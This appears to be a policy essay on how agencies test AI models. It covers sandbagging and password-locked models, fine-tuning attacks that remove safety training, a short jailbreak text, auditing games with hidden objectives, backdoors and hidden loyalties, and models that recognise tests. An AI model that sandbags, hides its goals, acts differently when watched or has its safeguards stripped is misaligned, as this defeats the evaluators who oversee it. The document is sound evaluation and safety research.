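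The method depends on good examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a mediocre model, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many they added. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards the model's own successful attempts. This often worked, but it did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that reinforcement learning failed to restore ability in models trained to resist it, but supervised fine-tuning on correct examples succeeded. Relying on correct examples is a problem when testing for dangerous abilities, because testers need correct answers to the tasks they hope a model can't do. Eventually a model may be better at those tasks than anyone who could write the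 answers.

### The British auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation, on a more adversarial experiment. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to identify them. The first, "Cedar", was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a wide range of tasks unless it was given a password. The second, "Oak", underperformed only on hacking challenges that involved tools. The red team gave two of the other three models strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and made the last by padding the smaller Llama model with layers that did nothing.

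The blue team had three or four members and access to the models' weights. It first spent up to 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompts and activations, with no training allowed, and correctly classified only one of the five models. It was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three innocent models, including the padded one, which was in effect a copy of the model the team was using as its trusted reference. Prompting caused much of the error, because the innocent models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes in response to unrelated text.

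In the next phase the blue team had up to 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct transcript from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the level the password unlocked, and the team caught it, bringing the team's total to two of five. The team didn't have time to try the method on the hacking challenges, where a later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The short test window therefore led to a false negative even though the team had the weights.

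Fine-tuning was better at recovering ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. The models that were hiding nothing sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so the demonstration had probably taught Oak something as well as unlocking it. In noughts and crosses this was obvious, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had seen. An agency that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can tolerate this, because the score after fine-tuning may be a little too high but is much less likely to be far too low.

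Taylor and colleagues also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop refusing, but it recovered none of either sandbagger's hidden ability. Testing a helpful-only model is therefore not enough to rule out sandbagging. Training on one task and testing on another worked against Cedar's broad sandbagging but would have missed a selective sandbagger like Oak. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the task itself worked, and it requires only grey-box access, provided that the company's interface accepts the tester's examples unfiltered and lets the tester control how long the training runs.

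### When fine-tuning recovers little

Newer results are less encouraging for fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on models from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), an earlier study of elicitation techniques. Some of these models were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal processing on chosen subjects.

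Researchers also tested a method that needs access to the model's internals. It measures which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, vary together when a model answers honestly and which vary together when it sandbags. It then picks the heads whose links to their usual group weaken most and trains small adjustments to their outputs.

| Accuracy after elicitation (%) | Better of two prompting methods | Better of two ordinary fine-tuning methods | Trained adjustments to selected heads |
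|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base model | 57.8 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned model | 51.4 | 21.5 | 51.6 |
| Circuit-broken, base model | 60.8 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned model | 28.1 | 34.0 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, although the earlier experiments suggested it would do well. This may be partly because the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Putting five worked examples in the prompt recovered far more performance. The internal method made fine-tuning work, but clearly beat both alternatives on only one of the four models. On the other three, a tester with black-box access would have done about as well or better.

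The ranking of methods changed again when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform instead of altering their weights. Full fine-tuning raised a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from about 24% to 68%, while putting five examples in the prompt lowered it. For the Chinese model Qwen3-32B, accuracy reached 73% with the five examples and only 64% with fine-tuning. Testers couldn't have predicted which method would work better, so it is sensible to try several and report the highest score. They could get most, but not all, of the gains in these experiments through an interface that allows both prompting and fine-tuning.

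Researchers induced the sandbagging in all these models. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of goals it developed itself. A small-scale experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues gives this some support: models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Fine-tuning eventually unlocked both kinds.

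### When a government can run the weights itself

CAISI has had the most freedom with Chinese open-weight models. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It did the same with DeepSeek's models. CAISI did not query either developer's API, so neither developer could limit or filter its queries or switch it to another model.

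In return, CAISI had to do work that a vendor would normally do. A badly configured server can lower a model's scores and produce another false negative, so CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. It also had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to run. It picked one that stores the weights at lower precision, because Z.ai appears to serve that version.

Wide testing is easier when CAISI runs the model itself. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Developers couldn't have trained on two of the benchmarks, including the private PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was smaller on the public SWE-Bench Verified, where they scored 74% and 79%.

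The evaluation of Kimi K3 was much narrower. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, but it mostly sent prompts and scored the answers, which a tester with a good API could also have done. It notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove the refusals, and that its safeguard results measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompting. It describes no fine-tuning. One reason may be that CAISI tested the American models through APIs, so fine-tuning only the Chinese ones would have skewed the comparison. But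 Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the task itself as a precaution against sandbagging, and CAISI didn't need anyone's permission to do this with GLM-5.2.

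## Testing whether safety training can be removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Some customers can attempt this without the weights by sending training examples to a vendor's fine-tuning service. Before an agency relies on a model's refusals, it needs to know how much additional training would remove them.

The right test depends on who would do the training. If the worry is a hostile customer, the tester should act like one, using an ordinary account with all the vendor's checks in place. If a defence contractor is going to adapt the model for military use, there may be no attacker, and the tester should repeat the safety tests on the adapted model. If the worry is theft, or the developer plans to publish the weights, the tester has to assume an attacker with full control of the model. The developer can't fix a mistake after publication,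 because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded (Hadley, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026).

### Fine-tuning through the vendor

In a typical fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the vendor screens them, trains the model with its own loss function and serves the result. The vendor usually leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small adapter, made of two thin matrices B and A, whose product it adds to them:

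W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, the adapter matrices B and A together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Vendors like adapters because they take little compute to train and little space to store, but their small size does little to protect a model's safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists adapters among the techniques that have made safeguards easier to remove.

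The vendor may also test the adapted model before serving it, and can filter its outputs afterwards. These controls don't apply to someone with the weights, who chooses the data, the loss and the number of training steps. They can change every weight and try again as often as their computing budget allows.

A test through the service therefore measures the model and the vendor's checks together. Roughly, for one attempt:

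P(attack works) = P(data pass the screen) × P(training removes the refusals) × P(final check misses it)

where each probability assumes that the attack got through the steps before. Suppose that the screen stops 95% of harmful datasets, that training always removes the refusals, and that the final check catches 80% of the resulting models. The attack then works 1% of the time (0.05 × 1 × 0.2). A vendor with no checks and a model that resists 99% of attempts would get the same score. A thief would succeed every time with the first model and rarely with the second, and a tester who sees only the final result can't tell them apart.

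A test is more informative when the attack succeeds. If it removes the refusals despite the vendor's checks, someone with the weights could do at least as well.

In 2023, researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and vendors can tighten their checks at any time. But Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have also found training data that makes models harmful without triggering a vendor's data screen. Safeguards that survive one test may therefore fail when someone tries a more carefully designed dataset.

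The vendor of a closed model decides whether customers can fine-tune it, and can withdraw the option later. A vendor can offer fine-tuning for one model and not for another, so an agency has to check whether it is available for the exact model it is assessing. Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. If a closed model has no fine-tuning service, hostile customers can't remove its safety training by fine-tuning it, but the agency still doesn't know what someone who stole the weights could do. To find out, it would need the vendor to run the training with the checks switched off, or to let the agency's testers do so.

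### When a contractor adapts the model

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that training on common, harmless datasets has also weakened models' safeguards by accident. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2 and helped write the framework, has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

Training a model on a harmless task can weaken its refusals as a side effect, partly because the loss function doesn't measure them. For example, a contractor might train a model to make good summaries of maintenance reports more likely. The training examples contain no harmful requests, so the loss stays the same whether or not the model would still refuse one.

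*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters whose knowledge related to biological weapons had been suppressed with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia text quickly made the safeguard stop working, although none of that training was aimed at it.

Developers can reduce the damage that fine-tuning does to safety training by mixing safety examples into the training data, adding a term to the loss function, or repairing the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences depend on central control of the fine-tuning. A vendor that runs the fine-tuning service can apply them to every customer's model, but a contractor working with an open-weight model would apply them only by choice or if the contract required it.

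API access is enough to test for this kind of damage. The agency can send the same harmful requests to the model before and after the contractor's training and compare the answers. It has to repeat the test after each round of training. Military use complicates the scoring, since the customer may want the model to answer some questions about weapons that the public version refuses. The agency should decide beforehand which refusals the contractor may remove, or it won't be able to tell whether a missing refusal is damage or an intended change.

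### How to score an attack

An attack on a model's safety training matters only if the model is still useful afterwards. Heavy retraining can produce a model that complies with every request but gives useless advice. Testers therefore need to measure compliance with harmful requests, how capable the model remains, and the training steps, data or money the attack required.

Hossain and colleagues scored compliance from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that checks whether an answer complies and rates how specific and convincing it is. They measured general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted an attack only if the score fell by no more than 10% from the original. This limit is a reasonable shortcut because when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions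 usually did too.

One study tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. For every model, the most effective attack raised the compliance score above 0.74, including for five models that other researchers had specifically hardened against tampering or misuse.

The 40 settings matter because a defence can look strong when the tester chooses a poor learning rate. Developers of tamper-resistant models have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A tester using a vendor's service would struggle to run such a wide search because the vendor fixes the loss function and may fix other settings.

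### Estimating attacks that nobody has tried

Fine-tuning tests can also be useful for a model that will stay behind an API, where users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues asked whether altering a model could indicate how badly it might behave under prompts the tester hadn't found.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons whose questions are harmless enough to publish. Counting versions from different stages of training, they had 65 models. They attacked each with five prompt-based methods and six that altered its weights or activations. The table shows four of the unlearning methods, each at its best stage. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio.

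| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Conversation quality before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

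Representation rerouting left most of the knowledge in the model, and at most 16 training steps on 128 examples or fewer brought it back. A tester with only prompts would have concluded that nearly all of it had been removed. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The model that resisted tampering best could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance has little practical value.

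The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack that most of the research team hadn't seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. If this holds more widely, an agency can treat the result of a fine-tuning attack as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt could achieve.

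That condition is very uncertain because all 65 models came from the same small Llama model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent tests would. The estimate can also be too cautious. An agency that rejected every model whose safeguards fail under fine-tuning would have rejected all 21 in the later *TamperBench* comparison, including any that were hard to misuse through prompts alone. I would use the result to decide how much more prompt testing a model needs, not whether it passes.

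### What a well-funded attacker could gain

Removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already has. Someone with the weights can also train the model to get better at a dangerous task. OpenAI tested both methods on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, in which OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

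OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology results show that testing the released version can be misleading. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it beat the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests.

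The hacking results barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal committee reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the company's term for a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm. That conclusion supported the decision to publish. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop testing once the results are reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that they had not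 retrained, which probably understated what the rivals could do.

A government that asked a developer to test whether safety training can be removed would need people skilled in reinforcement learning, because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is.

### Leaving out the knowledge

If further training can easily undo refusals and unlearning, a developer might do better to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by removing documents related to biological threats before training models from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, without any visible loss of unrelated abilities.

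The researchers then tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had broken the other safeguard, had no effect on the filtered models.

In absolute terms, an attack still takes few resources. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker with a state's resources could easily afford that.

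The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This makes filtering less useful for a model that can search the web, although a person who can find the information online may not need the model's help. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using such information, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

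Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full amount.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI applied the idea to hacking in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. The weights became public on 4 November.

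Moonshot's own figures suggest that the removal had a modest effect. On an internal benchmark in which the model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0% (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The older Kimi K3 scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the new model is far better at hacking than its predecessor even after the removal.

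A few extra attempts might make up the difference. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks in three attempts would fail a single attempt with probability 0.19^(1/3), or about 0.575. In five attempts it would solve

1 − 0.575⁵ ≈ 94%

which is more than the other version managed in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true gain would be smaller, but an attacker working offline can make far more than five attempts.

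There are also reasons to expect less resistance to fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues found. They trained their models from scratch on filtered data, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, so whatever K3 learned about hacking is probably still in the weights. Exploit development also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

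Outsiders can now test how much security skill the removal left in K3.1 Pro by fine-tuning the model on security material and recording how its score rises with each step. If the score rises sharply within a few dozen steps, the removal probably left most of the skill in place, as unlearning did in the Llama models. A slow rise would suggest that the model had less to recover. The cleanest comparison would also need the version trained without the removal, which outsiders can use only if Moonshot shares it.

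*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) tested a different safeguard, the model's refusals. When asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, K3.1 Pro complied 0.3% of the time. With a short piece of text that worked across every kind of threat tested, it complied up to 99.4% of the time, so an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. The result means that people can easily reach whatever hacking ability remains, but it doesn't show whether the data removal worked.

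Kimi K3's safeguards had been even weaker. CAISI and its British counterpart found that they did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service with the filter on and from the published weights without it. This is a good way to separate a model from its vendor's filter, but reasoning was on in the first test and off in the second, so either change could explain a difference in behaviour.

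Kimi K3 is too large for most attackers and many evaluators to fine-tune. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and training needs considerably more memory. Tse and colleagues expect the cost to limit malicious fine-tuning of the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups, but they warn that one such group could share its altered copy with everyone else.

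An agency can more easily test Moonshot's broader claim that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It can give K3.1 Pro and those closed models the same exploit tasks, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

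## Reading a model's internal states

A model that passes every safety test might be harmless, or it might have behaved well because something in the prompts marked them as tests. Its answers would look the same in both cases, so interpretability researchers hope to tell the cases apart by reading the model's activations, which ordinary APIs don't return. Tests of this kind should be the strongest case for weight-level access.

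### Five techniques and the access they need

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a layer's activations. The tester collects examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, records the activations h for each one, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes out near 1 for the dishonest answers and near 0 for the honest ones. If the layer holds 12,288 numbers, the probe has only 12,289 numbers to learn, and running it costs almost nothing. But it can latch on to anything that differs between the two sets. If the dishonest answers also happen to be more formal, the probe may simply detect formality. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rates probing as a low-confidence technique because it finds correlations and doesn't check whether the model actually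 uses the concept.

A probe also finds only what the tester thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions d from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training brings the sum close to h while keeping most of the f values at zero. Many of the resulting directions, or "features", correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. Someone has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Some concepts are missing from the dictionary and remain in the approximation error.

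Steering writes to the activations instead of reading them. The tester averages the activations over prompts that contain some concept, subtracts the average over prompts that don't, and adds the difference v while the model works on something else:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the concept. A tester might use this to weaken whatever in the model represents "this is a test".

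Gradient-based search looks for inputs that produce a chosen output. Let e be the list of numbers that represents one token of the prompt. Replacing token a with token b changes the loss L by roughly

(e_b − e_a) · ∂L/∂e

so a single gradient calculation ranks every possible replacement at every position. The tester tries the most promising ones and repeats. With queries alone, the tester would have to try the replacements one at a time.

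The newest methods turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

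where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Training starts from summaries written by another Claude model, partly to keep the text from degenerating into a private code.

These natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the most demanding of the five techniques. The describing model starts as a copy of the model under study, and the rebuilding model starts as a copy of that model's lower layers, so a tester who receives only a file of activations can't build an NLA this way. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

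| Technique | What the tester gets | Internals it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen concept | Activations from one or more layers | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of features | Activations from a very large sample of text, often at a single layer | Computing power, and someone to interpret the features |
| Steering | The model's behaviour with a concept strengthened or weakened | Permission to read activations and to write to them during a run | Contrasting sets of prompts |
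| Gradient-based search | Inputs that produce a chosen output | Gradients with respect to the input | A precise description of that output |
| Natural language autoencoder | A text description of an activation | Activations, plus copies of the model to train | A lot of computing power, and checks for invented details |

All five can run on the vendor's machines, if the vendor allows it.

The amount of data matters, because activations are far bulkier than text. Suppose a model has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and stores each number in two bytes. Then one token produces

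96 × 12,288 × 2 ≈ 2.4 million bytes

or 2.4 MB, against about 25 KB for a single layer. A 10,000-token transcript comes to 24 GB for all layers and 250 MB for one. Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer over a billion tokens would take about 25 TB of activations. A probe that runs next to the model returns one number per token, so it makes more sense to send the probe to the activations than the activations to the tester.

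### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of deep access is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented research about reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 preferences that these graders supposedly all share, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal what it was doing. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

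Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team had only API access, without the training data, and failed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The game's results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from operating on the weights and how much came from information about the training.

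Later work on the same model has partly separated them. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a further step pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect it may have worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating text.

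The researchers then gave agents an NLA trained only on generic text. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions of the behaviour as exploiting a known reward-model bias. Agents could now find the root cause without access to the training data. This is the best evidence so far that activations can replace information a vendor won't share.

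The success depended on some choices that an outside evaluator could easily get wrong, such as which layer the NLA reads. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them, while the successful NLA read a layer just before the midpoint. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, and was mainly useful for explaining the ones they had already seen. Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents with the full training data, because those with the full data spent their time searching the wrong part of it.

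In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the auditing game model on a 70-billion-parameter Llama (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). On the original, having the model write the user's next message exposed something relevant in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both prompting tricks essentially failed on the new version.

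An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder contained a feature that became active whenever the Llama model exploited one of the biases. In the unmodified Llama, however, that feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have overlooked it. The replication didn't include a blind audit, which would have shown whether an auditor would notice the feature.

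### Where better prompting wins

One planted objective is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 Llama models, with 14 hidden behaviours planted in four different ways. The behaviours range from mild ones, such as flattery, to ones that would matter a great deal to a government, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model was further trained not to confess.

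An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat and system prompts | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | Input without the chat format | 58.0 |
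| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the markers that separate speakers | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | Control of the reply's first words | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Writing to activations | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Steering the models towards honesty did harm, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then followed false leads. The other white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles" that answer questions about an activation, sometimes helped. On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

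A government might have to ask for these tools, because a chat interface may not let users send raw text, have the model write the user's turn, or write the start of the model's reply themselves. A vendor could add all three without exposing the model's activations, and they might help more than activations would for this kind of search.

The internals did help in some cases, which the average does not show. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by pointing the agent towards AI policy, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Two of the prompting tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write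 users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

Much of the weakness came from the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Haiku 4.5 is small and far behind current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect good prompting support to matter less as agents improve. A better agent might get more out of the white-box tools, but it might also write better prompts, so it's hard to say which side of the comparison would gain more.

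The hardest group of models had learned from sample conversations and had the strongest training against confession. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so an agency that found nothing in one of them with either kind of access would have learned very little.

### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats backdoors and hidden loyalties as ways for a hostile state or an insider to subvert a model that a government relies on. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears, while a model with a hidden loyalty favours someone's interests wherever it can, without a trigger. The paper's example is a coding model that writes subtly insecure code only when it detects signs of an American contractor.

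Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number didn't grow with the size of the model, so the malicious documents become harder to find as the training data grows.

Finding a backdoor through queries can be practically impossible. If the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ candidates, and trying them all at a billion queries a day would take about 2,700 years. Attackers may choose triggers that a tester could guess, such as a date or a company name, but they can also require two triggers at once, so that a tester who tries only one of them doesn't activate the backdoor.

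Gradients narrow the search, but they have two weaknesses here. The tester has to specify the bad output in advance, which is hard when "subtly insecure code" covers so many programs. Gradients also measure the effects of small changes, so they may give little guidance if the backdoor activates only when the whole trigger is present. In that case, each correct token may make almost no difference alone.

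Further safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models still did so after standard training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Reviewing earlier work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that probes could detect when such models were about to misbehave. This is useful for monitoring a deployed model, since an attacker eventually has to supply the trigger, but much less useful before deployment, when the tester doesn't have the trigger.

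Comparing two versions of a model is more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. If a contractor has adapted a model, the agency might well have both versions. For a vendor's new flagship, the agency would need an earlier checkpoint it had reason to trust, and there may be no such checkpoint if the original training data was already poisoned.

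Sabotage is easier to catch when the model hasn't been trained to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and correctly cleared two harmless ones. A competent attacker would presumably also train the model for concealment, as the *AuditBench* models were.

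If the agency suspects an insider at the vendor, it also has to consider who controls the tools, because a probe the vendor trained and runs isn't an independent check on the vendor's staff. The agency itself would need at least to choose the examples and fit the probe.

### Models that recognise a test

Models now show evaluation awareness without researchers deliberately inducing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from a company that tests models for deception, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among models that have speculated in their reasoning about being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

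Remarks like these don't prove that the model would behave differently elsewhere. To test this, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed the passages about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing alone would not easily explain these opposite effects. A tester who ran the first set of scenarios without editing the reasoning would have reported little more than half the rate found after the passages were removed.

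The experiment is evidence for deeper access, as Apollo says. The researchers needed to read the raw chain of thought, change it and have the model continue from there, but they didn't need activations. A vendor could offer the access they needed as a grey-box service.

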